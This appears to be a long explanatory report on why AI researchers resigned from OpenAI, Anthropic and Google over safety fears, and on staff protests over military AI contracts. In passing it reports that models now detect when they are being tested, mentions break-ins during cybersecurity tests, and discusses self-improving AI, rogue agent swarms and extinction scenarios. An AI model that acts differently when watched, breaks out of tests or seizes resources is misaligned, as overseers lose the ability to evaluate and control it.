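| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance researcher | Human-level AI by about 2027, probably ending badly | Gradual loss of trust in its leaders | It would not behave responsibly when it mattered | Founded a forecasting group |
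| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-leader of the Superalignment team | Dangerous machines smarter than people | A long dispute over priorities and computing power | It put products before safety | Joined Anthropic |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI, November 2024 (announced January 2025) | Safety researcher | A race that nobody makes safe in time | No single event; alarm at the pace | Little about OpenAI alone | Wrote about AI policy |
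| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Leader of safeguards research | Several connected crises, including AI | No single reason | It faced pressure to set its values aside | Planned to study poetry |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher | Self-improving superintelligence that might kill everyone | Models harder to monitor, and pressure to race | It understood the danger and raced anyway | Left the industry |

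These cases differ more than the table suggests. For example, Hinton praised the company he was leaving, and Anthropic's founders left one AI company to start another.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. Several senior colleagues left around the same time, including his sister Daniela Amodei, who ran safety and policy, and together they started Anthropic in 2021. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, he said a group inside OpenAI had strongly believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without limit, and that they would need alignment as well as size.

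Amodei has denied the popular story that the group left OpenAI over its deal with Microsoft. He says they left because arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and people who trust each other do better to leave and pursue their own.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI but kept developing AI because they thought they could build the same technology more safely, which is an early version of the race argument. Worried OpenAI staff could then move to Anthropic, as Leike did in 2024. Anthropic also added a strong competitor to the race, which Coxon later made one of his main complaints.

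### Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, and he had worked at Google for a decade when he resigned in May 2023. He told The New York Times that he no longer believed general AI was decades away. Lichtenberg (2026) says in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton left specifically so he could speak freely about risk.

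On the day the interview appeared, Hinton wrote on Twitter that he had not left Google in order to criticise it. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how his words affected the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He was also 75, and told reporters it was time to retire. His departure is therefore a poor example of someone losing trust in an employer, since an employee of any AI company, however careful, might have wanted the same freedom.

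Hinton also told the Times that he consoled himself with what he called the usual excuse, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He was applying this replaceability argument to his past career, whereas other people use it as a reason to stay.

Hinton has continued to speak about the risks of AI. The day after Coxon's posts in September 2026, he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

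### OpenAI's losses in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to align AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that month.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

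The complaint about computing power carries more weight than most of what leavers say, because chips can be counted, while researchers and managers can disagree endlessly about whether a company has a good "safety culture". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised 20% of computing power and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips.

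Sutskever's reasons are much less clear. Lichtenberg describes him as leaving amid disputes over how much priority to give safety. He had voted to remove Altman the previous November, in a board revolt that collapsed within days. But in his farewell message, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI). He then founded Safe Superintelligence. His actions suggest that he wanted a different approach, but unlike Leike, he did not publicly accuse OpenAI of neglecting safety.

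William Saunders, who worked on the Superalignment team, had already left in February. He said in an interview that he had asked himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme, which took huge risks carefully, or the company that built the Titanic. He decided he did not want to end up working for "the Titanic of AI". In September 2024 he told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might be as little as three years away and that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about it on its own. He also said that, for long periods, weaknesses in the company's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models.

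Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, thinking about how the company and governments should handle AGI. He joined in 2022 hoping that the company would invest much more in safety as its systems became more capable, but concluded that it would not. He left in April 2024, writing on the forum LessWrong that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

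Kokotajlo's forecasts explain some of the urgency. In June 2024 he told The New York Times that there was an even chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. With AGI possibly only three years away, he had less time to wait for a company to improve than someone who expected it in thirty. He later founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development.

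### How many safety staff left OpenAI

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that around 16 remained. He did not think those who left had coordinated their departures, and described people individually giving up.

This is probably the most useful number available on the subject, but it is one former employee's count, made from outside the company about four months after he left. It depends on whom he included in a loosely defined group, and it provides little evidence of why the other 14 or so people left. John Schulman, another co-founder, left for Anthropic the same month to concentrate on alignment. He wrote that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving, and that the company's leaders had been very committed to that research.

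Schulman may have been polite and Leike angry, but they were describing the same company within three months of each other. Both left OpenAI for its rival Anthropic to do similar work. An outsider who knew only about the move would probably have guessed that they had the same motive.

### Adler and Sharma

Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, including on tests for dangerous abilities. He left in November 2024 and announced it at the end of January 2025, writing that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". When he thought about saving for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would make it that far.

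Adler criticized the whole industry. He wrote that no company had a solution to alignment, and that the faster they raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time. Even a company that wanted to be responsible would feel pressure to speed up, because others could cut corners to catch up. If he is right, moving to a more careful company does not solve the problem, which may be why Adler began writing about AI policy instead of following Leike to Anthropic.

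Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, published his resignation letter in February 2026. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI and biological weapons were only two. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He made no specific accusation against Anthropic, and said that he hoped to study poetry. His letter fits poorly with Leike's and Coxon's warnings, although *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) treats it as the same genre and the same warning.

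Sharma's letter can be read as expressing fear of AI, exhaustion, or a wish for a different life, and any one of these should not be singled out as the reason for leaving. News reports often paired Sharma with Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week, but Hitzig objected to advertising.

### What Coxon wrote

Jacob Coxon was 27 and had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous quantity of text and other data. His work on capabilities makes him unusual among the people in the table. Saunders, Leike, Adler and Sharma all worked on safety and were worried by the kind of research he did.

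Jacob Coxon had long known the argument that AI could be dangerous. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), he came across Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* while at school in Oxford. A former colleague, Will DePue, described him to the Wall Street Journal as a "normal researcher" who understood the risks about as well as his peers did and was never the loudest critic among them.

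Reports differ on when Coxon posted. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, gives the day as Monday, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives late Tuesday, and copies of the posts are dated 9 September. Tuesday is right, and Nolan's Monday seems to be a slip. The time stamp is 00:04 UTC on 9 September, which was 5:04 p.m. on Tuesday 8 September in California. X also includes the time in each post's identification number, and the number of Coxon's first post gives the same minute.

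In seven posts, Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

The charge against Anthropic is harder to answer than the one against OpenAI. If OpenAI's staff have not thought enough about the danger, better information might change what they do. Anthropic's staff already have that information and, on Coxon's account, have concluded that the danger is a reason to build the technology, so another warning would not help.

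He also wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that executives who sounded calm in the press expressed fear in private. Colleagues could confirm or deny that people in the industry believe this, but that would not settle whether the belief is true. Much of the coverage treated the two questions as one.

### What made him leave

Coxon explained the decision more fully in an interview the next day. Axios' *Scoop* reports that his breaking point was the combination of models becoming harder to monitor and companies being under pressure to win. He said that models now detect when someone is testing them, and that this had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also mentioned the summer's break-ins during cybersecurity tests.

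He did not reveal any wrongdoing, although the headline of that report calls him a whistleblower. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Saunders's account of OpenAI's security was closer to ordinary whistleblowing, since it described a failure that someone could have investigated.

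Coxon had also not been at Anthropic for long. He told Axios he had spent four months there, and he left before any of his shares vested. Paddo cites a report that he joined only in July, which would make it about two months, and says some critics put it at six weeks. Coxon's own figure seems the best available. He knew OpenAI much better, and his description of Anthropic is a newcomer's impression.

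凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026) reports that he went further in a question-and-answer session on X a week after resigning, largely blaming Anthropic for starting the latest race towards self-improving AI. He said Anthropic had believed the race was inevitable and pushed so hard that OpenAI had to drop side projects such as Sora, its video generator. He also thought Anthropic's leaders distrusted the Chinese and American governments too much to believe negotiation could work.

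In the same session, Coxon said that Anthropic's leaders wrongly used consequentialism, the view that only results matter, to justify taking part in the race. He said that if the race is inevitable, you should not join it. His position reverses the usual argument that you should join because the race is inevitable. It makes sense for someone who thinks the work is wrong whoever does it, like George, the chemist in Williams's example.

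Coxon has two objections to Anthropic, and they need different evidence. His moral objection would hold even if the race were proven unstoppable. His claim that Anthropic started the race depends on how OpenAI's managers made their decisions. Coxon worked at OpenAI until earlier in 2026 and may have seen some of this himself, but a company can drop a video generator for many reasons, including its cost.

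### The case against Coxon

In his sixth post he suggested that the companies might need "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and in his fifth he argued that a private company should not be deciding this on its own. He did not say who would enforce a ban or when it would end. Forlini (2026) complained that he had failed to answer the most essential question, what anyone should do about the danger, which is a little unfair because he did suggest a direction.

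Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, rejects the whole prediction as preposterous. Hamiel argues that Coxon was confident about technology that does not exist, that superintelligence is speculative, and that there is no evidence for a sudden takeoff through self-improvement. Hamiel recommends asking anyone who predicts extinction how it would happen, and expects the answer to be that a very powerful AI would somehow figure it out.

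This is a fair complaint about the posts, which mention systems that could "hack anything" and acquire resources but do not explain how that would lead to anyone's death. It applies less to longer accounts by other people, such as Scher and colleagues, which do set out the steps. Coxon also did not claim that the dangerous systems already exist, and told CBS News that AI was safe for people to use today (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill"*). Zeteo reported that he said on CNN that what scared him was AI being used to make itself more intelligent.

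Hamiel also thinks the companies like talk of AI killing everyone, because it implies that their AI is powerful, and powerful AI attracts investors. Coxon had anticipated this suspicion and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He gave up the shares he was about to receive from Anthropic, which is some evidence for his claim, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. The suspicion applies more strongly to executives who stay and issue similar warnings before a stock-market listing.

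Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, makes a more personal objection. Goertzel describes Coxon as a long-time believer in AI doom who belonged to an organised movement before he worked at either company, and who chose when to act with that movement's help. Much of the coverage had described him as a programmer who was frightened by what he was building.

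Goertzel's account has some merit. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the posts appeared, so they were not spontaneous, though paddo regards this as an ordinary press embargo. And if Coxon had feared superintelligence since he was a schoolboy, his resignation is poor evidence that he saw something newly terrifying inside Anthropic. But Goertzel's account leaves open whether the fear is justified, and it doesn't explain why a number of current employees, some much more senior than Coxon, said publicly that he was right.

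### Those who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half of Coxon's posts. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he also stressed that the risk from current models was low. Like Coxon, he worried about what AI might become once it helped to build its successors.

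Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on AI oversight, posted in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years. Nolan reports that Marks said they continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Marks added that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards ...".

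Marks also wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This fits with what Coxon said about the private fears of executives and, if true, would count against the idea that only excitable junior staff believe in the danger. A confidential survey of each company's staff, sorted by seniority, could test the claim, but the companies have not published one.

Others expressed similar concerns. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely literal extinction was, but called the current pace "frankly terrifying". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that preventing such an outcome had been his job there. Drake Thomas of Anthropic promised readers that he and his colleagues were simply scared and not doing clever marketing.

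These replies are good evidence that the fear is sincere. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) adds that its reporters had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly concerned. The replies are weaker evidence of how common the fear is, because people who agreed with a very popular post had an obvious reason to say so, while employees who thought Coxon was badly wrong had little to gain by disputing him publicly. As for whether the fear is correct, Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, and agreement among several colleagues who read the same arguments adds less than the same number of independent judgements would.

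The replies show that a belief in extreme danger was not enough to make people leave. Hubinger and Coxon worked for the same company, had similar fears, and agreed that it had no adequate plan. As Stanciuc presents it, Coxon decided that the race argument was no longer a good enough reason to work there, while Hubinger decided that it was.

Joe Benton, then a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied in September that Coxon's account was "broadly accurate" and later left for METR, an outside evaluator. Benton's move was a third response to the same fears, because Benton left Anthropic but, unlike Coxon, continued to work on the problem professionally.

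### How the companies replied

Neither company responded at first to Huamani of the Associated Press. An Anthropic spokesperson then said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. City AM reports that the company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its policy on when to slow development. Anthropic also said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models. OpenAI declined to comment to three news organisations, according to paddo, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution".

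Anthropic's first answer mostly missed Coxon's point. It cited good safeguards on today's models, but Coxon had said that those models were not dangerous. He objected to where the company was heading and who had agreed to it. The remark about pacing was more relevant, but it concerned the release of models, and an unreleased model could still help build its successor.

Dario Amodei came closer to replying. On 12 September he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), quoting The New York Times, describes it as a call for a global slowdown. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* highlights his warning that swarms of rogue AI agents might control the internet within perhaps six months. On 13 September he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

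Paddo compared Amodei's essay with Coxon's posts and found that the two agreed about the danger but little else. Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon did not want a private company to decide, but under Amodei's plan Anthropic would set its own pace while outside evaluators watched. Amodei also repeated to CNN that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology, which was the belief Coxon had identified as the trouble with the company.

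Paddo's conclusion that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing" is too harsh on the agreement itself. Chief executives don't often concede that a departing critic is mostly right, especially a few weeks before they hope to sell shares to the public. Still, Amodei gave Coxon no reason to come back.

### The motives that recur

Nearly everyone in the table thought the danger was near, or at least much nearer than they had once believed. They probably had to believe this before they would consider leaving over it. But the belief alone can't explain why they left, since Hubinger, Marks and many others share it and have stayed in their jobs.

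The two groups differ more in how much they trust their companies' leaders. Saunders and Kokotajlo stopped believing that OpenAI's leaders would make responsible decisions, and Leike stopped believing that they shared his priorities. Hubinger, by contrast, thinks that his employer is doing its best. Coxon falls somewhere in between. He did not accuse Anthropic's leaders of bad faith or of ignoring the danger, but he opposed their strategy, however sincere they were.

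Where people go after leaving seems to depend on whether they distrust one company or object to the race itself. Leike had lost trust in one company and could solve the problem by joining another that he trusted more. Adler and Coxon objected to the race, which includes every frontier AI company, and neither went to a rival. These cases are too few to show more than a pattern to look for in future departures, and Kokotajlo does not fit it neatly, since he distrusted OpenAI in particular but still went to work outside the industry.

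Only Leike's case clearly involves a lack of resources for safety work. People often cite this as a general reason for departures, perhaps because his statement was so memorable. The complaint would be natural for someone who ran a team and had to ask for computing power. Coxon worked in pretraining, which usually gets that computing power.

The wish to speak freely was central to Hinton's departure and mattered to Kokotajlo, who refused to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI. For most of the others, it is hard to tell whether speaking out was a reason for leaving or a result of it. The employees who replied to Coxon under their own names said more or less what he had said and kept their jobs, which suggests that leaving was not always necessary for speaking out.

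### Why a count of resignations would mislead

This evidence comes from people who chose to explain themselves in public, and they are unlikely to be typical. Someone with a dramatic reason for leaving has more to write about than someone who was bored or had a better offer, and reporters are more likely to cover the dramatic story. Others keep quiet because they have signed an agreement, want to work in the industry again or dislike attention. If Kokotajlo's estimate is roughly right, about 14 safety staff had left OpenAI by August 2024, and only a few had publicly criticised the company. The rest may have shared Leike's fears or, like Schulman, had no complaint.

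The statements are also written to persuade. People who have just given up a job for a cause tend to describe a clear decision with a clear reason, and leave out other factors such as a bad manager, tiredness or a long commute. Sharma's letter may be so hard to classify partly because he simplified his account less than the others did.

The lists of departures that circulate after each new resignation make these problems worse because they count unlike cases together. In a careful article, Lichtenberg calls Coxon's resignation at least the fifth notable "safety-motivated exit or mass statement" since 2023. The earlier four include the July 2026 letter, whose signers were still employed, and the departure of Hinton, who had no complaint about his employer. The count omits Saunders, Kokotajlo and Adler. Another writer with equally sensible criteria could have counted three or fifteen. Zeteo's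 list of nine experts sounding the alarm similarly combines Coxon and Turner, who had left, with people who had not.

Even an accurate count of resignations over safety would need a baseline. Frontier AI companies hired thousands of people between 2023 and 2026, and staff routinely leave fast-growing technology companies. Ten resignations over safety would be alarming in a group of 30 safety researchers but barely noticeable in a workforce of several thousand. The count might rise because more people were frightened, or only because the companies had grown.

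The size of a resignation's audience is also a poor guide to whether its warning is true. Leike's post drew about 6 million views and Sharma's about 1 million, while Coxon's had reached 169 million by 13 September, although Coxon was much less senior than Leike and gave a similar warning. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's timing was better, since public opinion had turned against data centres during 2026, and that a cascade may explain the rest of the difference. In a cascade, people come to believe a claim partly because so many others seem to believe it. This can happen as easily with true claims as with false ones, so the larger audience is no reason to believe Coxon more or less than Leike.

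The companies could produce much better figures. They know how many people worked on safety each year, how many left, and how that compares with turnover in other teams. Many employers also ask departing staff why they are leaving. If an outside body collected this information in confidence from several companies, it could show whether safety researchers leave unusually often and how many leave out of fear.

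## Refusals over military, surveillance and commercial uses

Alex Turner shared Jacob Coxon's concern about human extinction, but he left Google DeepMind in June 2026 because Google had agreed to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) explained that he could not stay in good conscience because the contract did not restrict autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

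Other people have left or protested over privacy, copyright or advertising. They object to products and contracts that already exist, so their objections do not depend on believing that superintelligence is coming. Many can also say what would satisfy them.

### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that detects and classifies objects in images from surveillance drones, which recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google won an 18-month contract to work on the project, according to Aiken, Kagan and Page's *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020).

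Many employees learned of the contract in March 2018, when the news site Gizmodo revealed it. Google said the software flagged images for people to review and was only for non-offensive uses. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, defended the deal at a company-wide meeting. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*, the protesters worried that the same software could improve the targeting of drone strikes. Both sides had a point, because the software only labels images, but people may rely partly on those labels when they choose targets.

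The protesters wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for warfare. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces the demands. Signature counts range from about 3,000 to more than 4,000, probably because people kept signing. The philosopher Peter Asaro and other outside researchers published a letter supporting the protesters.

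About a dozen Google employees resigned over a Pentagon drone contract. One said they could no longer in good faith recommend Google to anyone, and so had to ask why they were still there, according to Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018).

In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and published AI principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. This was less than the protesters had asked for, because Google completed the existing contract and the principles still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity. But the principles had some effect, since Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract later that year.

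Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work from Google, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Employees who wanted no part in targeting had got their way, but Google's withdrawal did not keep the software from the Pentagon.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions from its principles, in an announcement that Demis Hassabis co-wrote. According to Turner, the company now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, and Hassabis told staff that nothing had changed. Turner replied that people commit to principles in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of them later. Turner's argument is stronger, because employees could previously check a contract against a list of forbidden uses, whereas the answer now depends on who weighs the benefits and harms.

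### KAIST and Joseph Redmon

The researchers who boycotted KAIST in April 2018 asked for much less than Google's staff did. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, organised the boycott. The researchers refused to visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its research until its president promised that its new defence centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The president, Sung-Chul Shin, made that promise within days, and they called off the boycott.

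The centre stayed open, and the signatories had not asked for its closure. KAIST said it had never intended to build such weapons. If that is true, the boycott won a public promise but may not have stopped any project.

As a doctoral student at the University of Washington, Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a fast program for finding objects in images, and released it for free. In 2018 he and Ali Farhadi ended a paper on its third version by asking what people would do with such detectors. They noted that much of the research happened at Google and Facebook, and that the military was another large funder. They disclosed in a footnote that Google and the US Navy's research office funded Redmon.

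In February 2020 Redmon wrote on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He had loved the work, but "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore". Two months later, other researchers released a fourth version of YOLO. Redmon's exit kept his future ideas out of the field, but he could not take back what he had already published. He might have attached conditions to the code, but he would have had little hope of enforcing them against a military.

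### Anthropic's two exceptions

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but did not allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 a Pentagon memo gave all AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use". In late February the Pentagon told Anthropic to agree by that Friday or be labeled a "supply-chain risk", a term the government had previously applied only to foreign companies.

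Much of the argument was about the word "lawful", which rules out less than it seems to. As legal experts explained in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and use AI to combine it into a detailed picture of someone's life. Turner adds that the law does not forbid autonomous weapons either.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove people from targeting decisions. If so, it could apparently have written both limits into the contract without giving up much. Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides might have meant different things by "autonomous" and "surveillance". The department may also have objected to a supplier setting any limits at all.

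After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with it, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own deal within hours. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that both rulings can stand because they address different legal bases.

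### Protests at OpenAI and Google

Employees of Anthropic's competitors Google and OpenAI supported it in an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. The letter asked the leaders of both companies to "stand together" and refuse the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Decoder counted nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google in the letter's first days, and the total was nearly 900 by 10 March. The letter did not ask either company to stop working with the military.

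More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. In another letter, to the heads of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, tech workers tied the dispute to contracts with immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Sam Altman later called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Customers had also boycotted ChatGPT, so the pressure on OpenAI did not come only from its staff.

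Google was negotiating too, and Turner spent two months trying to influence the terms. He organised a petition from about 250 colleagues asking Dean to oppose a bad deal. He spent his holiday writing 25 pages of contract language that would have permitted uses such as missile defence but ruled out targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people. A seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed them by up to ten days. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, but Turner says they never gave him an assessment.

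In April more than 560 Google employees, including over 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work, a broader demand than Anthropic's. Their reason was that classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so harmful uses could take place without the staff knowing, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*.

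Google signed anyway. Its contract states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that Google must also remove safeguards that block a lawful use. OpenAI's contract seemed to offer a firmer guarantee on surveillance, though the company had published only part of the contract.

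Google gave in to staff protests in 2018, and there are several plausible reasons why it did not do so again. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, blamed layoffs, which make employees easier to ignore, and Google's decision to close many of the internal mailing lists that protesters had used. The 2026 letter drew about a thousand signatures, a quarter of the number on the Maven letter, at a company that had roughly doubled in size. Google's competitors had also accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had just shown what it might do to a company that refused. This last reason may matter most, since there was no such example in 2018.

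Turner also blames senior colleagues. Dean, Hassabis and others had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner thinks that supplying AI to a military that wants such weapons, with no power to restrict how the military uses it, breaks that pledge. The signers could answer that failing to prohibit such weapons in a contract is not the same as supporting them. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current models are too large and slow to run on a drone, but worried about the precedent for later models. Dean had left Google by August 2026, though no public information connects his departure to the deal.

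Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned on 20 October. She worked on using AI to save energy in power grids. Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori came to call this work "building the nice face of the devil". She first objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. The contract forbids the companies from denying service to particular parts of the Israeli government. Google says that Nimbus is not directed at sensitive or classified military work. Liguori protested inside the company for months, and stopped working when the Pentagon deal became public.

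DeepMind staff in Britain are also seeking union recognition. In a 2024 letter, about 200 employees, some 5% of the total, asked the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. On 12 November 2026 two unions applied to a government committee for a ballot on recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000 and quotes the company as saying it had acted in good faith throughout. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers want the right to refuse particular projects on ethical grounds.

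### The case for defence work

Advocates of defence work often appeal first to a duty to soldiers. Alexander Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, wrote in 2020 that people who ask others to risk their lives owe them the tools to do the job. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a similar argument when the company bid for a large Pentagon contract in 2018, and added that taking part would give Microsoft a voice in how the military used new technology.

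Others stress what would happen if democracies fell behind. While refusing the Pentagon's terms, Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies against autocratic adversaries. Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project for a similar reason.

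Another argument is that an AI company shouldn't overrule the military on lawful operations, because voters can remove a government but have no vote on the company's policies. Altman made a version of this point when he said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. An army that plans around a supplier's model also has reason to fear that the supplier might withdraw it during a war.

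The argument about voters is strong against a company that wants to approve each operation. It is weaker against one that states two exceptions before signing, because the government can buy from someone else, as it did, and weaker still against a single engineer who declines to help. Smith's hope of influence is easier to test. Hassabis has also defended being involved in these decisions, and Turner replied that this involvement had not produced one binding limit in Google's contract. Turner did credit internal review with one success, because Google had apparently stopped bidding for a drone contract on ethical grounds.

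Turner was willing to accept the whole claim about falling behind. He argued that even if the world's democracies depended on military AI, Google could supply the defensive uses and refuse the rest. Few people in this dispute supported or opposed all military work, and most disagreed about exceptions.

### What researchers say they would refuse

Surveys also suggest that researchers distinguish sharply between military uses. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading AI conferences. In September and October 2019, the survey asked each person whether they would support or oppose other researchers working on two of three applications. Answers were averaged on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

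| Application | Strongly opposed | Average answer | Opponents who would do nothing if their employer took it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 | Under 1% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 | 4% |
| Military logistics | 6% | 0.5 | 8% |

Of the respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Most respondents (59%) supported Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract, while 9% opposed it.

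Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) seemed to find a friendlier attitude when Aiken and colleagues surveyed 160 AI professionals at US companies in spring 2020. Among those who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative.

The two results are compatible, because "a project with defence funding" could involve weapons or weather forecasting. CSET tested this by describing different contracts to different respondents. It found that 86% were willing to work on predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief, compared with 42% for giving American soldiers augmented reality headsets for combat. Concern about causing harm was the most common reason for refusing defence work, and interesting problems were the most common attraction.

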